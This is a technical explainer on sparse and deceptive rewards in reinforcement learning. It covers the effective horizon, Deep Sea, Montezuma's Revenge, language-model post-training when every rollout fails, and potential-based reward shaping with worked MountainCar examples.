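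The effective horizon did somewhat better at predicting how much a stronger starting policy would help. In 82 of the Atari and Procgen environments, the researchers gave PPO a policy trained on human play or on other levels of the same game. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.57.

### What the effective horizon leaves out

Calculating H exactly requires a full table of the environment, which designers rarely have. Even for BRIDGE, the researchers had to limit episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, and in most of the Atari games each action lasted half a second. They also compared GORP with PPO and DQN on seven full-length Atari games. GORP beat both in two games and one of them in three others, so the approach isn't confined to short episodes.

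The calculation also treats every step as a separate problem, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. In a 30-step version of Pong, the effective horizon predicted about 5 billion steps of training, and GORP took over 80 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 150,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned how to hit the ball once and reused the skill in later rallies.

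Finally, the effective horizon describes learners that explore at random. One of the gridworlds that PPO and DQN failed to solve, a room crossed by streams of lava, has only 85 states. An algorithm that systematically tries unfamiliar actions is guaranteed to solve it within 51,000 steps, while the prediction from the effective horizon is about a trillion steps. A long effective horizon can therefore be a reason to change the exploration method instead of the reward.

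Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, found that difficulty measures based only on the table of states are, on their own, poor predictors of how well neural-network learners perform. This is because much of the difficulty lies in how the environment presents its states to the network.

### Environments with random results

GORP memorises a fixed list of actions, which doesn't work if the same action can have different results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to such cases. They modified the BRIDGE environments so that each step had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still got at least 95 per cent of the way from the lowest possible return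 to the highest.

Their new algorithm, SQIRL, may not reach the same state twice, so it can't rely on averaging several attempts from there. Instead, it trains a neural network on random episodes to predict the return from each state and action. It then updates these predictions k - 1 times, using the action with the highest predicted return in the next state. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 modified environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP.

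SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Where SQIRL and PPO both succeeded, their training times had a rank correlation of 0.83. This supports the idea that PPO succeeds largely where random behaviour is informative. But the researchers tuned k and m separately for every environment, and they present SQIRL as a tool for understanding other algorithms rather than a practical replacement.

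### Difficulty scores that rank tasks wrongly

Other researchers have tried to get a difficulty score from random networks alone, without a table of the environment. One such score, policy information capacity (PIC), measures how much a network's weights tell us about its return:

PIC = H(R) - average of H(R | θ)

Here H(R) is the entropy of the returns across all networks, not the effective horizon, and H(R | θ) is the entropy of the returns for a single network with weights θ. If all networks get the same returns, PIC is zero and the task counts as hard. A related score, POIC, replaces the return with a measure of whether the episode was optimal.

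*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both scores on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. The arms had one or two joints, and the reward was either dense and based on distance or sparse and changed only at the target. With Soft Actor-Critic, the two-joint arm was harder to control and the sparse reward was harder to learn from. Standard Soft Actor-Critic failed to solve the two-joint task with the sparse reward.

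The scores, based on 10,000 random networks per task, contradicted some of these results. With dense rewards, PIC was highest for the two-joint arm, implying that it was the easiest task. By POIC, the two-joint task was easier with the sparse reward than with the dense one. However, both scores ranked the three sparse-reward tasks correctly, and simple plots of the random networks' returns also agreed with the training results.

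Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random networks cover too little of the space of policies and stay fixed, while a real learner moves into new regions as it improves. A success-rate test has the same limitation: it can show whether learning is likely to start, but not how it will continue.

### Why the frequency of reward is a poor measure

Counting how many transitions are rewarded is not a substitute for running test episodes, because the count doesn't account for where the rewards are. Adding a thousand cells to the far left of the twenty-cell corridor would make its reward much sparser, yet a coin-tossing agent would succeed just as often, because it could never reach most of the new cells in forty steps. Success can also become rarer as rewards become denser, as it did when Molinghen and Lenaerts disabled unrewarded moves in their small grid world.

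The two researchers argue that it matters more whether the agent is rewarded for steps it must take to reach the goal. They define a *bottleneck* as a smallest set of transitions that separates the start from the goal, so every successful route uses at least one of them. If none of these transitions earns more than the base reward, the bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics". Crossing a laser in their cooperative game is an example.

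Molinghen and Lenaerts tested five learning algorithms on a version of the task with four agents and three lasers. Two of the algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to find useful intermediate goals on their own, but after training for 4 million steps they did no better than a simpler method. The researchers suspect that both can identify an intermediate goal only if reaching it leads to some reward. When the researchers added a reward for crossing the lasers, all the algorithms learned to complete the task.

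## Games, robots and language models that start with no reward signal

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, is probably the best-known large task whose default reward gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from. The player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of ladders, ropes and deadly skulls, and the default reward is the game's own score. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the task to the first room, where the agent earns 100 points for fetching a key, 300 for opening a door, and nothing for anything else. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 correct decisions. An agent that acts at random almost always dies before then and scores 0, however close it got to the key.

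In 2015, DQN learned to play many Atari games well, but it never scored above zero on Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million frames of play, as Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi recount in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They point out that such a failure can have causes other than distance. A reward close to the start can be just as hard to find if it exists for only a few steps.

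For several years, general-purpose learners could not match even an inexperienced human at the game. By 2023 the best of them scored about 11,000 points, more than twice an amateur's score and roughly enough to finish the first level. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports an average of 196,312 points over ten training runs and 263,111 in the best run. The human record is 1.3 million, according to Catacora Ocana and colleagues.

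Mhammedi and Cohan's method searches the game for high-scoring routes by saving and restoring positions, and trains an agent only after finding them. Agents that have to play each game from the beginning do worse. In Lintunen and Machado's October 2026 comparison, no agent outscored the human reference player on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, although their own agent did best.

Two other Atari games have even less helpful rewards. In Private Eye, a detective game, an agent needs about 600 correct decisions in a row to obtain the gun, an important early item. In Pitfall!, the player also loses points for touching obstacles such as rolling barrels. An untrained agent is more likely to lose points than to gain any, so it probably learns to avoid obstacles instead of exploring. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent learning from a single stream of play that has finished a game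 of Pitfall! with a score above zero.

### Deep Sea

The same difficulty appears in Deep Sea, a task small enough to analyse exactly. It is part of bsuite, a set of diagnostic tests that Osband, Doron and colleagues introduced in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and drops one row at every step, moving left or right as it falls. The episode ends after N steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it moved right every time. Each step to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and steps to the left have no penalty. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so it can't succeed by repeating one action.

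One step to the left puts the prize out of reach for the rest of the episode. An agent that chooses left or right by coin toss therefore succeeds with probability 1/2^N, where N is the number of rows. It succeeds about once in a thousand episodes with 10 rows, once in a million with 20, and once in 10^15 with 50.

In grids with 12 or more rows, the small penalty for moving right makes the reward deceptive as well as sparse. A coin-tossing agent can reach the prize only if its first step is to the right, and its chance is then 1/2^(N-1), where N is the number of rows. With 10 rows, that step adds 0.002 to the expected return, which is more than the penalty of 0.001. With 12 rows, it adds only 0.0005 and the penalty is 0.0008, so an agent that measured its average returns perfectly would learn to start by going left.

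Osband and colleagues ran three learners for 10,000 episodes on grids of 10 to 50 rows. DQN and A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value estimate, did poorly. Only Bootstrapped DQN, a version of DQN designed for exploration, scaled well to the large grids. An agent in the 50-row grid can reach only 1,275 cells, so the number of states is not the obstacle.

### Robots rewarded only at the goal

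Many simulated robot tasks give a reward only for reaching the target. This is the default in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a large maze. Adroit, a set of tasks for a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, also rewards progress by default, but the user can switch to a single reward for finishing. An untrained controller almost never finishes, so with only that reward, nearly all its episodes return zero.

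Mhammedi and Cohan tested AntMaze and three Adroit tasks with only the goal reward. They ran their search 100 times per task and counted the frames until it first succeeded. They then used the routes the search found to train controllers that saw only camera images.

| Task | Median frames to first success | Longest search | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in a nail | 24,142 | 73,306 | 100% |
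| Open a door | 224,338 | 943,066 | 98.1% |
| Move a ball to a target | 69,546 | 8,015,087 | 95.2% |
| Walk through the maze | 8,517,186 | 48,332,904 | 96.1% |

The search chose actions at random but held each one for several steps, much like the policies that reach MountainCar's goal by luck. In the hand tasks it received an extra reward for first touching the handle, hammer or ball, and in the maze it abandoned any attempt in which the robot flipped over. With only the goal reward, the search would presumably have taken longer. The final training phase used only the goal reward and required far more frames than the search.

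Searches in the ball task took anywhere from 2,137 frames to about 8 million, probably because the positions of the ball and the target change a great deal from one search to the next. Mhammedi and Cohan know of no earlier method that solved the hand tasks from images and sparse rewards without human demonstrations. A later section covers another approach, relabelling a failed attempt as a success at a different goal.

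### What pretraining changes

A pass-or-fail reward for a language model is at least as sparse as the score in Montezuma's Revenge. A program checks the model's whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns 1 or 0. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts.

But developers start from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, rather than from a random policy, and on many tasks some of its attempts succeed from the beginning. In a blog post, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) attribute much of the success of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to this head start.

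The head start is larger on some tasks than on others. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *all-fail group* for a set of attempts at one task that all receive zero reward. GRPO learns nothing from such a group. With five attempts per task, about a third of groups are all-fail when the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent are when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

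### Four methods that earned no reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, set up a task on which every attempt fails. The model has to find a path through a star-shaped graph, which has several separate branches leading out from a central node. It is given a list of connected nodes, the centre and the tip of one branch, and writes out the path from the centre to the tip. It earns 1 if the path is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of length ten.

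A program that picked a branch at random and copied it out correctly would be right one time in ten. The model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was never right, so it must also have made mistakes while following the branches. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
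- VinePPO scores each step of the model's reasoning separately. It has the model finish the answer several times from the points before and after a step, and credits the step with any rise in the share of correct answers.
- Progress Rewards works in a similar way, but a different policy, called the prover, finishes the answers. The method adds these step scores to the ordinary reward.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one correct answer among N attempts, which should encourage the model to vary its attempts.

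None of the four methods ever earned a reward. The researchers ran VinePPO and Progress Rewards about five times longer than the others because each of their iterations takes about five times as long.

Several of these methods had no official code, so the researchers had to write their own, and a fault in their versions could have explained the result. To check, they trained the same model on a smaller graph, Degree-3-Path-3, where it succeeded about 20 per cent of the time before training. All four methods learned this task, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, as earlier research had found.

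### Why the progress estimates were also zero

VinePPO and Progress Rewards should in principle give useful feedback on an answer that turns out wrong. But they measure progress by the chance of eventually succeeding. The credit for a step is

V(after the step) - V(before the step)

where V is the share of correct answers among several completions from that point. VinePPO used three completions per point. If the model never finishes correctly from either point, the credit is 0 - 0 = 0, however sensible the step was. Small chances of success don't help much either. If one completion in a hundred were correct, three completions would still all fail 97 per cent of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh tried using more completions, without success.

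With Progress Rewards, the prover's success rate matters instead. The standard prover takes the best of four answers from the original model, and here all four were wrong. The researchers then tried two stronger provers, trained on other sets of graphs, that solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs. These provers gave non-zero credit to about 50 and 60 per cent of the steps, but the model still didn't learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps a prover may be useless to a model that doesn't know how to continue from it.

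Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed in a different way. It does change the model after failures, and it weights failed answers more heavily the more often the model fails. When nearly every attempt failed, it pushed the model hard away from whatever it had just written, and the output again degenerated into repetition. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero, because a wrong answer gives very little information about which of the countless other answers is right.

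### Adding easier examples

The researchers then kept the same reward and learning method but changed the training tasks. They trained the model with ordinary Dr. GRPO on an equal mixture of the hard graphs and easier Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which have five branches of length five. The model learned the easier graphs first and then began to solve the hard ones.

Some easier graphs didn't help. When the researchers mixed in graphs with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which isn't enough when there are ten. When they mixed in graphs whose branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward levelled off at around 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the tasks. But a mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so a designer may not need to know in advance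 which examples will help.

Prakash and Buvanesh think the medium-sized graphs teach skills that also work on larger ones, such as following a branch to its end without errors and then going back to try the next. Their results support this, since the weaker of their two stronger provers solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs after training only on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs.

The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, for which a program can generate easier versions on demand. The researchers leave open whether the approach works as well for mathematics or programming. They write in their blog post that supervised training on a stronger model's correct answers also helped on the graph task, but that it keeps later learning close to the kind of answers in those examples.

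### A model that was stable but didn't learn

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. The model ran commands in a sealed environment. In the first run, it earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

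That run collapsed within 30 training steps. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma notes that almost the only gradient came from rare, noisy successes, and that nothing in this run kept the entropy from falling. This seems a more likely cause than Verma's other suggestion, that the model settled on a short, safe output, because the reward gave a four-token failure the same 0 as a long one.

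Over the next five runs, Verma changed the settings until training was stable. One change was to add rewards for intermediate behaviour, such as running commands and producing edits. These rewards got rid of the all-fail groups, but they also rewarded activity that didn't help fix the bug. The last run stayed stable for 146 steps without improving. The average reward was 0.18, slightly below its value at step 16, and only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test.

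Verma concludes that a model of this size can't solve enough of these bugs for this kind of training to get started, but limits the claim to the reward, set-up and small number of tasks tested. Hou and colleagues, however, had more success with a smaller model. Their 8-billion-parameter model already solved 11.2 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, and training it with ordinary GRPO on 3,200 other programming tasks raised its score to 15.9 per cent. The starting policy and the choice of tasks may therefore have held Verma's model back more than its size did.

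### Video models on mazes and FlowFree

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it uses the same model and the same kind of reward on an easier and a harder task. The model receives a picture of a puzzle and generates a video of the solution, which a program checks against the rules. In Maze, the video has to trace a path to the exit. In FlowFree, it has to connect pairs of coloured endpoints with paths that don't cross.

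The original video model solved neither type of puzzle. After supervised training on videos of correct solutions, it solved 66.1 per cent of the mazes and 2.4 per cent of the FlowFree puzzles. The researchers then trained it for 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on mazes rose steadily to 72.9 per cent, but on FlowFree it was still only 2.5 per cent.

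Zhu and colleagues explain that successes on FlowFree are too rare for comparisons within a group to be informative, but this may not be the whole explanation. They normally used groups of 16 attempts, and if every puzzle had the same 2.4 per cent chance of success, about a third of the groups would contain at least one success. A likely reason for the lack of progress is that the successes came mostly from a few easy puzzles, while the rest produced groups in which every attempt failed.

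The researchers' main method gives partial credit, for example for keeping the endpoints in place, connecting cells of the same colour and filling the grid. This helped on FlowFree, where the pass-or-fail reward had failed, but the model still solved only 7.9 per cent of the puzzles. It solved 72.2 per cent of the mazes, about the same as with the pass-or-fail reward.

### Repairing failed attempts

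Hou and colleagues developed a method, called SPLICE, specifically for all-fail groups. Their agents fix software bugs or answer research questions by searching through documents, and a single attempt can take dozens of turns. Groups that contain both successes and failures go through ordinary GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, SPLICE does the following:

1. A stronger model, with 122 billion parameters, reads one of the failed attempts and the feedback on it, and chooses a point from which to try again.
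2. It writes three short alternatives from that point, each no longer than 30 per cent of an average attempt.
3. After each alternative, the model in training takes over and tries to finish the task three times.
4. SPLICE discards any alternative that never led to a success. The model in training learns to imitate the others, with more weight on those that succeeded more often.

In one example, the task was to fix a division by zero that occurred when a program saved an empty array. The failed attempt passed all 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug. The stronger model went back to the point just before the first edit and wrote three alternatives. These led to zero, one and three successes out of three. SPLICE discarded the first alternative and weighted the other two at 0.12 and 0.88.

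Like VinePPO, SPLICE scores a piece of work by how often the model in training can finish the task afterwards. VinePPO's estimates were all zero because that model also had to write the steps. In SPLICE, a more capable model writes the steps, so the chance of success can rise from roughly zero to a third or more within one short segment.

Hou and colleagues trained two models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved. The results after training are averages over three runs.

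| Training | 8B model, software | 8B model, research | 9B model, software | 9B model, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| GRPO, with full solutions to failed tasks | 19.7 | 23.5 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| Full solutions first, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| SPLICE | 25.7 | 29.3 | 61.2 | 50.7 |

SPLICE did best in all four columns and clearly beat plain GRPO. It beat supervised training followed by GRPO by only 1.3 points on the software tasks, about the size of the differences between runs, but it used the stronger model less.

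The full solutions in the third row solved 55 per cent of the failed software tasks that the stronger model attempted, while SPLICE's short alternatives led to success in only 31 per cent. Yet training with SPLICE led the 8B model to later solve 18.9 per cent of the software tasks it had initially failed, compared with 15.9 per cent for training with full solutions and 8.1 per cent for GRPO alone. Hou and colleagues think the model learns less from full solutions because they take it through situations it would never reach by itself. In another experiment, they had the 8B model imitate everything the stronger model wrote after the chosen point, which lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.7 to 22.3 per cent.

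Which model finished the attempts mattered less. When the stronger model finished them, the score was 26.2 per cent, which was no clear improvement, and the method used four times as many of the stronger model's turns. This fits poorly with Prakash and Buvanesh's suspicion that their provers failed because they differed too much from the model being trained. But Progress Rewards uses the stronger model only to score the learner's own steps, while SPLICE uses it to give the learner better steps to copy.

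### Where the first success comes from

In the Atari games and Deep Sea, the initial policy is a network with random weights. A language or video model starts with what it learned in pretraining, and often in later supervised training. The tasks it trains on also matter, because a model can use what it learns on one task to solve another.

The 8B model's results on its own training tasks show this. Before training, it solved 99.4 per cent of the 342 tasks classed as easy, 0.5 per cent of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2 per cent of the 1,771 hard ones. Its overall success rate was about 11 per cent, although it almost always failed on nearly nine tasks in ten. Plain GRPO still raised its success rate on the hard tasks to 6.4 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from rare successes on the hard tasks, but some probably came from skills practised on easier ones, as in the graph experiment.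 SPLICE raised the success rate on the hard tasks to 15.4 per cent.

If neither the initial policy nor easier tasks produce a success, a very long search may find one in a game or simulator, where attempts take few resources. Each of Mhammedi and Cohan's searches of Montezuma's Revenge ran for 400 million frames. A person can also provide the first success. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes an agent that reached 74,500 points by practising from selected moments in one recorded human game.

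Long searches are much less practical for software agents. The 9B model took about 84 turns per attempt on the software tasks, so an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would need about 840,000 turns per success. SPLICE avoids the long search by using a stronger model, but this only works if one exists that can solve the part of the task where the learner fails.

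## Adding rewards for progress without changing the best policy

If an agent never reaches the goal, its designer can reward it for getting closer. This kind of reward shaping easily goes wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

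If the agent had earned 1 point for each metre of progress towards a distant goal and lost no points for moving away, it could have earned about 40 points per lap by riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres. Each lap would bring the bicycle about 40 metres closer to the goal and then take it back. After 25 laps, the agent would have earned about as much as it would for riding to a goal 1,000 metres away, and it could keep circling for more.

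Klassen (2016) gives a smaller example in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so without discounting the agent can earn an unlimited amount by moving back and forth forever. Discounting limits the total but doesn't always solve the problem. The discounted rewards for moving back and forth forever sum to about 51 points with γ = 0.99, which is less than the reward for reaching the goal, but to about 501 with γ = 0.999.

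Learners do find such loops. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for every move right or down in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. Over 100 episodes, the agent got worse at reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO on two small MiniGrid tasks with a bonus for every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent learned neither task in any of the 20 runs. It collected about 11 points in bonuses in an episode that ran out of time, while the default reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

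### Making the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives the default reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position, so a move forward earns an extra 3 points and a move back costs an extra 3. A move forward and back then totals -2, the same as before shaping.

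To see why this works in general, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes -γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way, except the last one, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) - Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. In both cases, the shaped return is the default return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and the differences in return between policies don't change.

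*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward. The guarantee covers only the discounted total, which no policy can raise by looping. Porteus established a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.

### What the guarantee says about other bonuses

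Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward can't be written in this form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B. Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to both. If the default reward gives 3 points more on the right-hand route, and some other bonus gives 5 points more on the left-hand one, the agent will learn to choose the wrong route. But if the default reward gives 6 points more on the right-hand route, the agent will still choose that route despite the bonus.

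The converse shows only that a designer can't rule out harm from other bonuses without knowing more about the environment, so such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that a simple bonus did much less damage in a pole-balancing task than in their grid. They explain that an endless loop can be useful in pole balancing because the goal is to keep the episode going.

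### The first experiments

As Klassen describes, Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. A move towards the goal therefore gained about 0.8 cells on average, so they estimated the value of a state as

Φ₀ = -(moves to the goal)/0.8

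In a 10-by-10 grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of -22.5 under Φ₀. Both Φ₀ and half of Φ₀ made learning faster, although the halved version was far from the true values.

In another test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each time it collected the right flag, the potential rose by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole task. This rewarded intermediate goals without letting the agent earn the same reward repeatedly, because each flag counted only once. Shaping with this potential also sped up learning, as did shaping with a more carefully tuned one.

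### An energy reward for MountainCar

The total energy of the car in MountainCar is v²/2 + U(x), where U(x) is the valley's potential energy from the earlier section. The climb takes only about 0.00166 units of energy, which is tiny compared with the penalty of -1 per step. Multiplying the energy by 60,000 and adding 50 gives a more useful scale:

Φ = 30,000v² + 50 sin(3x) + 50

This potential is 0 for a car at rest on the valley floor and about 100 for a car at rest at the goal. Gravity only converts one kind of energy into the other, so apart from small errors caused by the discrete steps, the potential changes only when the engine runs or the car hits the wall. The engine changes it by about 60 × a × v per step. At a speed of 0.02, pushing in the direction of motion earns about 1.2 points, coasting earns nothing, and pushing the other way loses about 1.2. With γ = 0.99, each step also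 subtracts 1 per cent of the new potential.

A designer might instead reward the car for moving to the right, with a potential that also rises by 100 from the valley floor to the goal. The table compares the two potentials along a successful route on which the car always uses full throttle.

| Point on the route | Energy potential | Position potential |
|---|---|---|
| At rest on the valley floor | 0 | 0 |
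| First stall on the right, x = -0.24 | 17 | 28 |
| Back at the floor, moving left | 34 | 0 |
| Stopped at the left wall, x = -1.2 | 72 | -66 |
| Arriving at the goal, x = 0.5 | 174 | 100 |

The energy potential rises throughout. The position potential rewards the first push to the right, then takes away 66 points over the whole run back to the left wall, which the car needs to build up speed. The best policy is the same with either potential because the car regains those points on the way to the goal, but an agent that has never reached the goal has no experience of regaining them. The position potential also can't distinguish a useful swing from a useless one. If the car keeps pushing right as it rolls back from its first stall, it returns to the floor with no energy, while pushing left brings it back to the same position with 34 points' worth.

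Rewarding energy also gives failed episodes different scores. Without discounting, and if the potential isn't set to zero when time runs out, a car that never moves still scores -200, while one that crosses the valley floor with 34 points of energy at the last step scores -166. A car that acts at random gains only about 4 points on average in 200 steps, but some episodes gain more than others, so the learner can compare them.

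### Position, height and speed compared

Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several potentials on a version of MountainCar with a limit of 2,000 steps. One potential increased with the car's position, another with its height and a third with the square of its speed. The last two correspond to the two parts of its energy. The car acted at random throughout training, and separate value learners used the resulting data. Every five episodes, the researchers tested the policy each had learned. They averaged the default returns over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes:

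| Potential | First fifth of training | Last fifth of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | -818.6 | -193.2 |
| Position | -346.7 | -295.1 |
| Height | -619.8 | -190.1 |
| Speed squared | -182.1 | -150.2 |

Shaping based on position helped a lot at first, but by the end of training the learner was about 100 steps slower than with no shaping. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't predict how good a policy will be after 100 episodes. Shaping based on speed worked best throughout. The car's behaviour was always random, so these gains can't have come from better exploration, and shaping must have helped the learners make better use of the same data. The researchers tuned the size of each potential beforehand, which a designer with a new task would also have to do.

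When the learner does control the car, a poor measure of progress can also affect what it explores. It led Lobel and colleagues' car to keep pushing right. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) notes that a potential based on position discourages the backward moves needed in continuous MountainCar.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trained PPO on MountainCar with rewards based on displacement, the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley in either direction. When they rewarded displacement at every step, the car explored further at first but then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the rewards. When they used displacement as a potential, the agent no longer exploited the reward, but it didn't learn any faster. They suggest this is because a car that climbs higher soon receives larger negative rewards as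 it rolls back. Total energy doesn't have this problem, since a car keeps its energy as it rolls back down.

### Shaping as a change of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner can get the same benefit without extra rewards if its designer adds Φ(s) to the initial Q-value of every action in each state s.

To follow the proof, imagine a shaped learner with estimates Q and an unshaped learner with estimates Q′. At the start, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Both learners then process the same step from s to s′ with default reward r. The shaped learner changes its estimate in proportion to

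r + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,·) - Q(s,a)

and the unshaped learner in proportion to

r + γ max Q′(s′,·) - Q′(s,a)

Replacing each Q′ with Q + Φ turns the unshaped learner's expression into the shaped learner's. The two estimates therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later step. Within any state, this difference is the same for all actions, so a learner that chooses actions by comparing their estimates behaves the same way in both versions.

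Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ - 1). The earlier result that a penalty of -1 per step acts like an optimistic start is a special case of this. With γ = 0.99, the potential is 100, which is the starting value derived before.

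Shaping therefore changes where learning starts but leaves the best policy the same. In MountainCar, the energy potential gives the agent higher initial estimates for states in which the car has more energy, and experience gradually corrects those estimates. Similarly, Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the shaping rewards cancel out of every PPO update if the critic has learned the default values minus Φ. The cancellation is exact only if the program handles the ends of episodes correctly and doesn't rescale the rewards. Many PPO programs do rescale them.

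Wiewiora also warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning by making the starting estimates too low. Even with a perfect potential, the starting estimates matter. If Φ(s) is the best return obtainable from state s, every best action has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With estimates starting at 0, the agent learned quickly but took a long time to settle, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. With estimates starting at -1 or 1, it didn't converge within 100,000 steps.

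### When an episode ends

When the potentials along a path cancel, a final term, γ^T Φ(s_T), remains. This term can change the best policy if the agent can influence where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state next to both with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above about 0.1.

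Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential if the agent only passes through it. When the episode ends, the final step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

The MountainCar energy potential illustrates this rule. The table lists the undiscounted return for a car that starts at rest on the valley floor.

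| Outcome | Default reward | Potential never set to zero | Zero at the goal only | Zero at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | -200 | -200 | -200 | -200 |
| Runs out of time with Φ = 95 | -200 | -105 | -105 | -200 |
| Reaches the goal in 110 steps with Φ = 100 | -110 | -10 | -110 | -110 |
| Reaches the goal in 130 steps with Φ = 130 | -130 | 0 | -130 | -130 |

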